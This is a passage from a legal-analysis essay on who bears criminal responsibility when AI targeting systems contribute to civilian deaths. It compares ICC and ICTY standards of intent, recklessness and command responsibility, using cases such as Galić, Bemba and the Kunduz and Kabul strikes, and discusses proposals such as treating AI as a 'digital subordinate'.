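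The tribunal also took a more objective approach to disproportionate attacks, asking whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The accused had to know the circumstances that created that expectation, but did not have to make the personal value judgement that the ICC requires. The judges applied the test to the shelling of a football match and found the expected harm to civilians clearly excessive, even though about half the victims were soldiers. Under this test, an officer who has a casualty estimate can't avoid liability by choosing not to consider it.

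*Galić* has limits as authority for AI targeting. The case concerned a long campaign against a besieged city rather than commanders who trusted a faulty identification. The judges convicted Galić of spreading terror among civilians, for which they required purpose, and then dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians. The ICC also doesn't have to follow the ICTY. Still, the ICTY's appeals judges upheld the recklessness standard in 2006, and *Galić* remains the main precedent for treating a knowingly dangerous attack as a war crime.

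### The general who ignored the warnings

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a case whose outcome depends on which of these standards applies. A general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city, knowing it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The general is under pressure to get results, dismisses concerns about false positives and lets the system run independently. It then mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

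Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if the applicable law accepts recklessness. Coco sees the general as like someone who fires a gun, because the machine is an instrument and not another person through whom the general acts. The table below shows how both courts' standards for the crime of attacking civilians apply to different beliefs the general might hold.

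| What the general believes | State of mind | Under the ICTY's standard | Under the ICC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon will hit the school, and that is the aim | Purpose | Guilty | Guilty |
| The weapon is practically certain to hit the school, which is regrettable | Knowledge | Guilty | Disputed |
| The weapon has hit civilians before and may do so again | Recklessness | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
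| The weapon is reliable (the general never read the incident reports) | Negligence | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Coco's general belongs in the third row, and the "probably" is quite uncertain. Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, and "prior incidents" could mean three mistakes in 1,000 attacks or 300. A defence lawyer would also point out that the earlier errors concerned people, whereas this one concerned a building. The most damaging fact is that the general dismissed the warnings, because this shows awareness of the risk. If prosecutors instead charged the general with attacking a school, recklessness might not be enough under the Rome Statute, according to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes.

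Coco also considers a version in which a data analyst hides the false positives, a software engineer overrides the safeguards and the general authorises the strike. All three can be jointly guilty if they are carrying out a shared plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime and each makes an essential contribution. A person can also commit a crime by omission. Someone who realises that the weapon is attacking civilians and has a duty to stop it can be guilty of its further attacks if they choose not to stop it.

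With a decision-support system, an officer would have had to approve the attack on the school. This makes the case harder to prosecute because the relevant knowledge is split between two people. The officer has seen the file on this building and believes it is a compound, while the general has seen the error reports but has never heard of the building.

### Is knowing the error rate the same as knowing?

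Suppose tests show that 10 percent of the targets a system proposes are wrong, and the people who review them catch none of the errors. Each strike then has a 90 percent chance of being aimed at a genuine target, and looks lawful if the other rules are met. But over 20 strikes, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the expected number is two. Over 44 strikes, the chance of at least one passes 99 percent.

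Even a very accurate system will almost certainly make mistakes if an army uses it enough. At the American pace of roughly 340 targets a day in Iran, a system with an error rate of just 1 percent would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one wrong strike every day. (The 1 percent is only an illustration.)

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If all 20 targets came from the same outdated database, there might be a 10 percent chance that every one was wrong and a 90 percent chance that none was. The expected number of errors would still be two, but the commander could no longer be nearly sure that at least one target was wrong.

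There is a decent argument that a commander who authorises 44 strikes knows that an attack on civilians "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander is practically certain that some civilians will be hit, and it seems irrelevant that the commander doesn't know which ones. Similarly, a person who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf knows that someone will probably die, even if they don't know who. Greipl also notes that if a person fires at a group without aiming at anyone in particular, it doesn't matter which of them is hit.

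But the comparison fails because the commander aims every strike at someone they believe is a fighter, and would presumably cancel any strike that turned out to be aimed at a civilian. An author can sincerely believe every sentence in a book while being almost sure that the book contains a mistake. Similarly, a commander can sincerely believe that each target is a fighter while expecting to be wrong about two out of 20. The *Elements* refer to the object of "an attack", so it is natural to ask what the commander intended in each attack.

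Treating knowledge about the whole campaign as intent would also make nearly every senior commander in history a war criminal, because every army that fights for long enough knows it will hit some civilians by mistake, with or without AI. Condemning only commanders who had no good reason to accept so many errors would avoid this, but that is a test of recklessness rather than intent.

Under the ICC's current standard, knowing how many strikes in total will be mistaken probably does not count as knowing that any particular strike will be. The total is still important evidence of recklessness. If a second check would take ten minutes and cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, skipping it over 1,000 strikes would mean about 80 more mistaken strikes. A commander who knew this and skipped the check would struggle to justify the risk.

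No court appears to have decided what a person must have intended or known to be guilty of a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. Bo, writing in 2025, knew of no prosecution for such a crime. The closest ICC doctrine concerns shared plans, because its test is whether the plan, rather than a particular act, is virtually certain to produce a crime. But the participants must still have the mental element for the crime itself, and the plan must produce a crime. An approving officer's honest mistake is not a crime. Some scholars want to apply joint criminal enterprise to AI. Under this ICTY doctrine, members of a criminal plan can be liable for foreseeable crimes outside it. Coco similarly objects that if only a machine did the unplanned act, nobody committed the further crime.

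Another approach is to ask whether the system is too inaccurate to use at all. The ICTY held that indiscriminate attacks, which strike civilians and military targets without distinction, may qualify as direct attacks on civilians. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement. This approach avoids the problem of adding up strikes, because with a 50 percent error rate even the first strike is as likely to be wrong as right.

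Maven's weaker results outside deserts suggest that the relevant rate is also the one for where the system is operating. Coco reports an argument that people can be responsible if they move a system from the environment it was trained in to one where it predictably fails.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what tends to happen when investigators find that nobody meant to hit civilians. AI is not known to have chosen the target in either strike, but in both, American forces misidentified the target, which is the kind of error that matters most for AI targeting.

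The American gunship crew who attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 were looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. When they entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, and the crew settled on a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the no-strike list.

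The military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none of them knew they were striking a hospital. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, said in April 2016 that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The personnel received administrative penalties, ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command, but nobody faced a court martial.

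Votel's explanation fits the ICC's standard better than the ICTY's. Under *Galić*, even if nobody knew the building was protected, investigators would still have had to ask whether anyone saw a serious risk that it was and fired anyway. The sensors pointing at a field might have been a warning, but a crew too confused to understand it would have been negligent rather than reckless. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, so the lack of intention didn't by itself rule out every criminal charge.

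On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota that analysts had followed for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, meaning that people interpreted what they saw to fit their existing beliefs. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. But Said called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He left any discipline to the commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

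The army penalised people for the Kunduz strike, where it found violations, but it found none in the Kabul strike and penalised nobody. Kabul is the more worrying precedent for AI targeting, because if each person made a reasonable decision based on what the previous person told them, investigators can find no culprit and little reason to discipline anyone.

### Heller, Bo and the case for a lower standard

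The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that AI doesn't create this problem. In passages that Bo quotes, he points out that a soldier commits no crime by attacking a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. He thinks an accountability gap for autonomous weapons should concern us only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than soldiers do, and so to cause fewer unpunished deaths.

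Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that anyone has to accept it remaining. Some of the causes she gives are choices, such as laws aimed at intended harm and governments' unwillingness to investigate unintended harm. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can deny blame. The targeteer can say they felt pushed into an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander can say they trusted the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. AI adds more people and steps to this process. Bo also doubts that AI can be compared with humans, because nobody has good figures for human targeting errors and most military AI works with people.

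In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) insists on making the comparison anyway. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He accepts that machines may not meet that test in dense cities for decades, if ever, but expects them to meet it sooner in the air and at sea. For the missing figures, he points to psychological studies of decision-making and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He sees no moral argument against using a machine whose unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than human errors do.

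Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. Heller may be right that an army should use the weapon that kills fewer civilians, but that doesn't settle how the law should treat commanders who take bad risks with it. A hospital that replaces a dangerous drug with a safer one still has to investigate overdoses. Bo gives reasons to expect AI to widen the gap, but doesn't show that it does. Software may even help prosecutors in one respect, because armies can have a measured figure for how often a targeting system misidentifies people, which they seldom have for a particular analyst. If a commander received a test report with that figure, the report is good evidence of what the commander knew.

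Bo expects the mental element for these crimes to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. Courts would then ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger of unintended harm. Because people will increasingly supervise machines, she also expects more cases about failures to intervene. Greipl favours allowing courts to convict people for risks they consciously accepted, which she thinks would encourage armies to set clear standards for AI and stop offenders from using its unpredictability as an excuse. Fairness would require applying this lower standard to everyone accused at the ICC, including those who never used AI.

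Like the Defense Innovation Board's test, a recklessness standard could reward commanders for not finding out about a system's risks. A commander who reads the test results and still uses the system may be reckless, while one who never orders any tests is at worst negligent. For exceptionally dangerous uses of AI, Coco discusses extending liability to people who were negligent, or even to people who took every care. Either would depart sharply from current international criminal law, and punishing people who took every care would be hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment must be deserved.

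Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes that courts presume commanders were reckless if they authorised a high-risk decision-support system or failed to prevent its use, unless they can show due diligence. This would cover commanders who avoid asking questions, because someone who never ordered tests could not show due diligence. But the presumption would be difficult to introduce at the ICC. Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from having to disprove a charge, and presuming recklessness achieves little in a court that requires virtual certainty. Member states would probably have to amend the Statute on both points. National courts could adopt the proposal sooner, since many countries already punish reckless killing in peacetime.

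## When does a commander answer for the crimes of subordinates who use AI?

International law already punishes some commanders for doing nothing. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes without having ordered or wanted them. (A commander who orders an unlawful strike is liable directly.) Coco sets out three elements:

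1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had already done so.
3. The commander did not do what was necessary and reasonable to stop the crime or to punish the people who committed it.

All three assume that a subordinate committed a crime, and this assumption causes most of the trouble with AI targeting. Suppose an analyst sees on the drone video that the people loading crates at the community centre are aid workers, but confirms them as fighters to meet a quota. If the strike kills them, the analyst has probably taken part in a war crime, and a commander who knew about this habit and let it continue may be guilty too. If the analyst had instead simply trusted the software's label, the same people would be dead, but the analyst would probably have committed no crime, so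 the commander might not be liable under this doctrine.

### Effective control

Effective control means the "material ability" to prevent or repress subordinates' crimes, or to submit the matter to the authorities. Rank is evidence of it but doesn't prove it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reproduces a list of signs of effective control that ICC trial judges drew up. They include the power to issue orders that people follow, to replace or discipline people, to start investigations, to withdraw forces, and to control weapons and communications.

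The officer who runs a targeting cell normally has this power over its analysts. It is less clear who has it over a contractor's engineers, or over a foreign intelligence agency that supplies the database. The *Čelebići* case at the ICTY shows that a person can have influence without control. It concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees. The judges convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he had command over the camp. By the same reasoning, an officer who supplies a unit with targeting software may influence every strike without having effective control over the people who use it.

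### What the commander knew or should have known

In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. He commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when Japanese troops killed thousands of civilians. American attacks had badly disrupted his communications, and the military commission that sentenced him to death never clearly found that he knew about the killings. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand, with two justices dissenting. Critics have objected ever since that the commission convicted him for being in charge.

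Later rules are more specific about the knowledge required. Under Article 86(2) of the First Additional Protocol, superiors can be responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The ICTY's statute used the phrase "had reason to know". In *Čelebići*, the judges took this to mean that a superior must have had information available, even if quite general, that gave notice of possible crimes. The appeals judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. A commander can be liable without having read the information, but not merely for failing to gather it.

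Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. Commanders are liable if they "should have known" about their subordinates' crimes. In 2009, pre-trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read this as a form of negligence that includes an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. So a civilian official who supervises analysts could escape liability where an army officer in the same position would not.

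American courts martial may require more. In 1971, Captain Ernest Medina stood trial because his company had massacred villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. The judge told the jury that it could hold Medina responsible only if he had actually known what his soldiers were doing, and the jury acquitted him.

### Which reports put a commander on notice?

Notice that AI targeting software makes mistakes is different from notice that subordinates are committing crimes, though the two are easy to confuse. A test report showing that one proposed target in ten is wrong may matter for the commander's own direct liability, but it doesn't suggest that any analyst is attacking civilians on purpose. Information about what the analysts do is more relevant. For example, a log might show that an analyst opened the video, paused on a frame with children in it, and confirmed the target ten seconds later.

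The table applies the ICTY's and ICC's standards to four kinds of information. No court has ruled on such a case, so the answers are predictions.

| Information | "Had reason to know" (ICTY) | "Should have known" (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst complains to the commander that a colleague confirms targets after seeing civilians | On notice | On notice |
| An audit showing the same thing sits unread in the commander's inbox | On notice | On notice |
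| The logs would show it, but a contractor holds them and the commander never asked | Probably not on notice | On notice if a diligent commander would have asked |
| A test report shows that 10 percent of proposed targets are wrong | On notice of mistakes, not of crimes | On notice of mistakes, not of crimes |

Complaints from outside the force can also alert a commander to possible crimes. If residents report that a strike killed a family at a farm, the commander may have reason to ask who approved it and what they saw. A single complaint may point only to a mistake, but a mistake is a less plausible explanation for ten complaints about targets that the same analyst confirmed.

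It is less certain how much a commander should have known about the software. Coco notes that courts could require a high degree of foresight and technical understanding, or only what was reasonable given how unpredictable such systems are. Zamani argues that the "should have known" standard may stop making sense when commanders neither control nor understand their systems.

That is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, but less so for decision-support systems. A commander doesn't need to understand a neural network to notice that analysts approve 99 percent of its proposals, or that nobody has opened the evidence folders all week. Software usually records analysts' behavior more fully than a paper process would. These records may make it easier to prove what a commander should have known, as long as the army keeps them and prosecutors can obtain them.

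### Necessary and reasonable measures

The leading case on the third element is Bemba's. He led a Congolese armed movement, the MLC, whose troops fought in the Central African Republic from October 2002 to March 2003. In 2016, trial judges convicted him of murder, rape and pillaging by those troops and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had set up an inquiry, had seven soldiers court-martialled and written to a UN representative about the allegations, but the judges thought he could have done far more. In 2018, the appeals judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

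The ICC's appeals judges held that commanders don't have to take every measure they can think of. Commanders may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on current operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes. Because almost anyone looks careless in hindsight, trial judges must identify a specific measure that was available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, rather than just list things the commander might have done.

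The majority found seven errors in the trial judges' reasoning, according to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018). For example, the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. They had also blamed Bemba for poor execution of the measures he ordered, and treated his wish to protect his movement's reputation as a sign of bad faith. A commander must act in good faith, but can also care about reputation.

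The two dissenting judges called the majority's analysis "deeply flawed". They noted that Bemba kept receiving reports of crimes while the crimes continued, and that he could not name any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* argues that the trial judges did consider his distance from events, several times. In the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, one expert objects that the majority set the bar "quite low", even though the Statute refers to "all" necessary and reasonable measures. A comment on the ICC Forum defends the narrower reading as fairer to commanders who face real logistical problems.

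For AI targeting, Spadaro gives examples of measures that a commander could take:

- training operators in how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off;
- limiting how much of the process is automated, and where and for how long people may use the system;
- requiring reports on attacks that used it, and having it reprogrammed if necessary;
- standing the system down until someone has fixed it.

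*Bemba* affects which of these measures a court could demand. Suppose a commander learns that two analysts on the night shift confirm targets after seeing civilians. The commander probably doesn't have to withdraw the software from the whole campaign if removing those analysts and reviewing their pending targets would stop the crimes. But if the crimes continue under their replacements, the commander has to do more. The commander must also preserve the logs and refer the analysts to investigators, because the duty to punish past crimes is separate from the duty to prevent new ones.

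The remoteness argument should be weaker for a commander who uses a networked targeting system. Bemba had difficulty sending investigators across a border, but an officer at a distant headquarters can often see the same video, scores and approval times as the analysts. Distance is therefore a weak excuse for not knowing that the cell gave each target 20 seconds, though it still makes it hard to learn who died, which video from above may not show.

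A written order to check every target wouldn't necessarily protect the commander either. If staff ignored it without the commander's knowledge, the commander has a defence under *Bemba*. But if the commander also demanded so many targets that nobody could obey the order, prosecutors could argue that the commander never issued it in good faith.

Prosecutors may also have to show that the commander's failure had some effect on the crime. Coco describes this as unsettled under the Rome Statute. If they must, a commander who skipped an audit could argue that it would have come too late to prevent the strike.

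### When the operator made an honest mistake

A commander can fail badly in every respect described so far and still avoid liability, because command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed, or been about to commit, the underlying crime with all its elements, including the mental one. If the software kept an operator from forming the necessary intent, the operator has committed no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

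Command responsibility can reward commanders for withholding information. If a commander receives alarming error reports and hides them from the analysts, the analysts' mistakes remain honest ones, so there is no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. Article 25 of the Rome Statute partly deals with this, since it covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that other person isn't criminally responsible. But prosecutors would then have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge, a difficulty that command responsibility was supposed to avoid.

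Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whose argument Spadaro discusses, think a commander can be liable even if the subordinate is innocent. They distinguish a justification from an excuse. A soldier who kills in lawful self-defence has a justification and has done nothing wrong. One who kills while severely mentally ill may have an excuse, but the killing is still unlawful, and on one view the commander is still responsible for failing to prevent it. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the commander's liability requires only the prohibited act, so an autonomous weapon that attacks civilians could meet that requirement.

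Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Applying the argument to human operators raises another problem. If an operator honestly mistakes civilians for lawful targets, the intention required for the crime of attacking civilians is missing, so there is no crime to excuse. To hold the commander responsible anyway, courts would have to accept that a war crime can exist even though nobody intended it.

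Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so a commander's liability depends partly on the mental element for that crime. At the ICC, an analyst who only suspects that the target is a civilian has probably not committed the crime of attacking civilians. If recklessness is enough, as it was at the ICTY, the same analyst may be guilty, and so may a commander who knew about the practice. Lowering the mental element for operators would therefore expose more commanders to liability. The need for a subordinate's crime is less of an obstacle for disproportionate attacks, because the approving officer usually sees an estimate of civilian casualties. An officer who knowingly approves a clearly excessive number hasn't made an honest mistake about the facts.

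Spadaro thinks the first wrong strike caused by a malfunction may be nobody's crime, but it puts both the operator and the commander on notice that the system is faulty. If the operator keeps using it with the required mental state, the commander becomes responsible for failing to prevent the resulting crimes. This argument is persuasive where recklessness is enough. At the ICC, though, one or two malfunctions would rarely make an operator virtually certain that the next strike will hit civilians, so even repeated wrong strikes might not be crimes.

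### Digital subordinates

Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility will need to change to deal with such weapons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat AI systems, including decision-support systems, as "digital subordinates" of the people who control them.

Commanders traditionally have to train subordinates, prevent violations and discipline offenders. Under the proposal, training a digital subordinate means designing it to comply with distinction and proportionality, testing it, and correcting its errors and biases. Preventing violations means monitoring the system while it runs and being able to override or halt it. Since software can't be disciplined, investigators would use its records to find the people at fault. Commanders would be liable if they should have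 known about violations, and would have to seek out information instead of blindly accepting the system's recommendations.

Scharf and Bazzy also widen the meaning of "commander" to include developers, procurement officers and operators. They argue that each exercises a kind of command over part of the system, so all of them could be liable. A developer whose biased training data leads to wrongful targeting would answer for it much as a field commander answers for badly trained troops.

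They prefer this to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. They also think it would avoid the need for a new treaty, if judges could adapt existing law. States are reluctant to accept new limits on their forces, and some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

The proposed duties are sensible, because a commander who tested a system, watched how people used it and asked for its error records would prevent many mistakes. The proposal would also cover commanders who carelessly failed to learn about the system's faults, whom the ordinary rules on direct liability mostly do not cover.

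As an account of criminal liability, however, it has the same problem, which is that there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. If a human subordinate committed a crime with the software, the commander can already be liable. If nobody did, calling the software a subordinate doesn't help, because software can't intend to attack civilians. Coco makes this objection about autonomous weapons, arguing that they are tools and that only legal persons who can form a guilty mind commit crimes. He thinks it unclear whether Article 28 would apply to a general who ignores a weapon's known errors, but he accepts that a superior can be liable when human subordinates misuse AI to commit crimes.

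Guido Acquaviva, another legal scholar, reads the article similarly. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite his point that the article's focus on humans makes it hard to apply to the conduct of autonomous weapons and may leave a responsibility gap.

Spadaro adds that people don't control weapons in the way that commanders control soldiers. Buchan and Tsagourias think the two kinds of control are alike, since a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or confine it to an area. Spadaro answers that this is true of every weapon, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. Training soldiers also relies on their common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them. Effective control includes the ability to punish offenders or send them to court. Since a commander can't do either to a machine, she concludes that a commander can't have effective control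 over one.

Scharf and Bazzy could reply that they move the duty of discipline onto humans, but this gives up much of the analogy. They also say that decision-support systems are not sentient and don't make decisions autonomously, and that prosecutors should look for the people to blame. Treating AI as a digital subordinate then seems to add only a way for courts to convict those people for negligence.

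If the wider definition of commander includes a procurement officer who bought the system two years ago, the requirement of effective control loses most of its meaning, because that officer can't stop tonight's strike or punish the analyst who approved it. States may have good reasons to punish careless designers and buyers of targeting systems, but that would be a new offence, and people would need to know about it before they could fairly be imprisoned for it.

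### Digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the AI as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as its accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to a group's crimes, in part by providing weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a commander who deploys an AI system despite known or reasonably foreseeable risks could likewise be an accessory to any resulting war crimes. This theory would again cover programmers and procurement officers.

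Katanga's conviction is a weak basis for this. He helped a group of people who meant to commit crimes, and he knew their intent. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute refers to "a group of persons", so Coco doubts that it can easily cover highly autonomous systems without coordinated human direction. Zamani also reads the *Katanga* judgment differently from Scharf and Bazzy. In his account, the judges declined to extend criminal liability to people who merely foresaw or accepted a risk.

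Aiding and abetting, another accessory rule, has similar limits. Coco explains that the ICC requires a person to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other tribunals have found it enough that the person knew they were assisting it. Under either rule, the assistance must lead to a crime, so an engineer isn't liable for aiding and abetting if the person they assisted made an honest mistake.

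Scharf and Bazzy hope that accessory liability would stop people from staying ignorant of how their systems work. But a rule that covers only *knowing* contributions would encourage ignorance, since people could avoid liability by learning less. They avoid this problem by including people who "should have known", but the provision that the judges used against Katanga doesn't include that standard.

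Existing law does cover a narrower case, in which officers plan to attack civilians and a supplier, knowing of the plan, keeps their targeting software running. The supplier may then be liable for contributing to the group's crime. Prosecutors don't need to treat the software as a co-perpetrator, because the officers are already co-perpetrators.

### Command accountability

Some scholars discuss changing the doctrine so that a commander's failure to act is an offence separate from the subordinate's crime. Coco suggests that the doctrine could then become a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including when AI is involved. This seems better than treating the AI as a subordinate, because it would punish commanders for their own failures, such as ignoring error reports, rather than for murder. But the change would need considerable legal development, and according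 to Spadaro, the prevailing view is that superiors currently answer for their subordinates' crimes.

The legal scholar James Kraska bases his approach, which he calls "command accountability", on how armies already treat their officers. Spadaro describes it as broader than command responsibility because it includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal punishment. Kraska argues that a commander is always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and tactics a force uses, including AI. Commanders answer to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions. He therefore concludes that AI creates no accountability gap.

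Most of these sanctions don't require a subordinate to have committed a crime. A superior can reprimand a commander, block a promotion or remove the commander from the post without proving that any analyst intended to kill civilians. The superior can also act on the commander's carelessness, such as never asking how often the software was wrong. Evidence that doesn't support a war crimes charge, such as an ignored test report, may still be enough to end the commander's career.

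Kraska's argument shows that someone can always be made to answer for an AI-assisted strike, but not that anyone will be. The American military could have used any of these sanctions after the 2021 Kabul strike but used none. Administrative measures are often private, so the victims' families may never learn who answered for the deaths or why. The superiors who decide on sanctions may also have chosen the software and demanded more targets, which would give them a reason not to investigate closely.

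## What must commanders make sure that their subordinates know?

A superior can discipline a commander for carelessly putting people in front of a targeting system without teaching them what they need to know. Article 87(2) of the First Additional Protocol addresses this kind of failure by obliging states to require that commanders, "commensurate with their level of responsibility", make their forces aware of their obligations under the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the duty to commanders of every rank, so it covers a sergeant who runs a shift of analysts as well as a general.

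Article 83 requires states to include the treaties in military instruction. Article 82 requires them to provide legal advisers, who advise commanders on how to apply the law and what to teach the troops about it. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* notes that Article 82 matches longstanding American practice. The Pentagon's law of war manual also tells commanders to make sure their forces know their legal duties. Failing to do so isn't necessarily a crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that a commander can violate the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime as the ICC defines it.

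### From the law to the tool

Read literally, Article 87(2) covers knowledge of the law, not software. An analyst who can recite the rule of distinction but has no idea how often the software mislabels trucks would know enough. But the law the analyst must know includes the duty to verify targets, which Article 57 places on people who plan or decide on an attack. Verifying a target is hard without knowing what the software has already checked, and how reliably. So there is a good argument that teaching the law to people who use a targeting system includes teaching them enough about the system to obey the law.

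An approving commander who never sees the raw data verifies a target largely by relying on the analyst, and can't do that responsibly if the analyst doesn't understand the tool. The Protocol's history gives this reading some support. The ICRC's *Legal advisers in armed forces* says that states added the article on advisers because fighting was becoming more complex technically as well as legally. One could object that an analyst who only recommends targets doesn't "plan or decide" anything, but this doesn't help the commander much, who still relies on the analyst's work. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made a point related to this objection when they reviewed the Protocol in the 1980s, asking for an understanding that the duty to call off a mistaken attack applied only to commanders with the authority to stop it.

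### What an operator needs to know

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, lists five things that commanders should know before they rely on AI to choose targets:

- how many people and objects of doubtful status are in the area;
- how well the system tells military targets from civilian ones;
- how often its data is updated, and how it weighs new information against old;
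- how far it leans towards not attacking when a target is ambiguous;
- whether it can hold back from certain lawful targets, such as schools that the enemy is using.

An operator needs much of the same knowledge, plus some practical knowledge about the screen and whom to call. The table shows who most likely holds each piece of information and a sensible way to pass it on, though this will vary between armies.

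| What the operator needs to know | Who probably holds it | How it could reach the operator |
|---|---|---|
| What the system was tested on | The developer and military testers | A description of the tests, taught before first use |
| Its error rates in the conditions at hand | Testers, and the unit itself if it checks past strikes | A briefing before each operation |
| The age of its data | The agency that maintains the database | A date beside each entry on the screen |
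| What its confidence score means | The developer | Practice on cases where the right answer is known |
| What it does not check | The developer and whoever wrote the unit's procedures | A checklist naming the person who makes each missing check |
| When to refuse or report | The commander and the legal adviser | Standing orders, rehearsed in exercises |

Test results can mislead people if the test data resembled the training data too closely. Devitt gives the example of a medical model that learned to predict serious Covid from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. Because the sickest patients were usually lying down, the model learned to treat lying down as a sign of serious illness. A targeting model could similarly learn to recognise a military truck by the desert depot behind it. An operator who knows where the test images came from has some chance of noticing when the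 system is being used in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

Confidence scores are easy to misread. Suppose software flags 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 10 percent of civilian ones. At a depot where 500 of 1,000 trucks are military, it will flag 450 military trucks and 50 civilian ones, so 90 percent of its flags will be right. In a town where only 50 of 1,000 trucks are military, it will flag 45 military trucks and 95 civilian ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong. The software's error rates are the same in both places, but an operator who learned to trust its flags at the depot will make bad decisions in the town. Other scores aren't probabilities. Christo's score of seven out of ten in the Airwars story doesn't necessarily mean there is a 70 percent chance that he is a fighter.

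The date on the screen may not show how old the data is. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a building's name last week, the entry may look new even though nobody has looked at the building for years. The operator needs to know when someone last observed the target.

Operators may also assume that software checks more than it does. A forecast of 12 civilian deaths from a strike on a headquarters depends on the building being a headquarters, and the program may take this from the target folder without verifying it. If the analyst thinks the program has confirmed the building's use, and the program's designers thought the analyst would, nobody will check how the building is used.

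Deciding when to refuse an order is harder. Under the American manual, subordinates can normally presume that an order to attack is lawful, partly because they may not know enough to judge proportionality. Subordinate commanders can also cancel an attack because of new information, unless ordered otherwise. The Joint Chiefs worried that under Article 57 any soldier could refuse to fight by claiming that the expected civilian harm was excessive, and that prosecutors might have to reveal secrets in court to disprove the claim.

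"Refuse unlawful orders" is therefore too vague an instruction for an analyst. It would be more useful to tell analysts to refuse to confirm a target if the evidence shows that it is civilian, and to report doubts they can't settle, such as whether the military advantage justifies 12 deaths. It would also help to teach them that, according to the manual, cancelling an attack doesn't imply that it would have been unlawful. People may speak up more readily if they don't have to accuse their commander of a crime.

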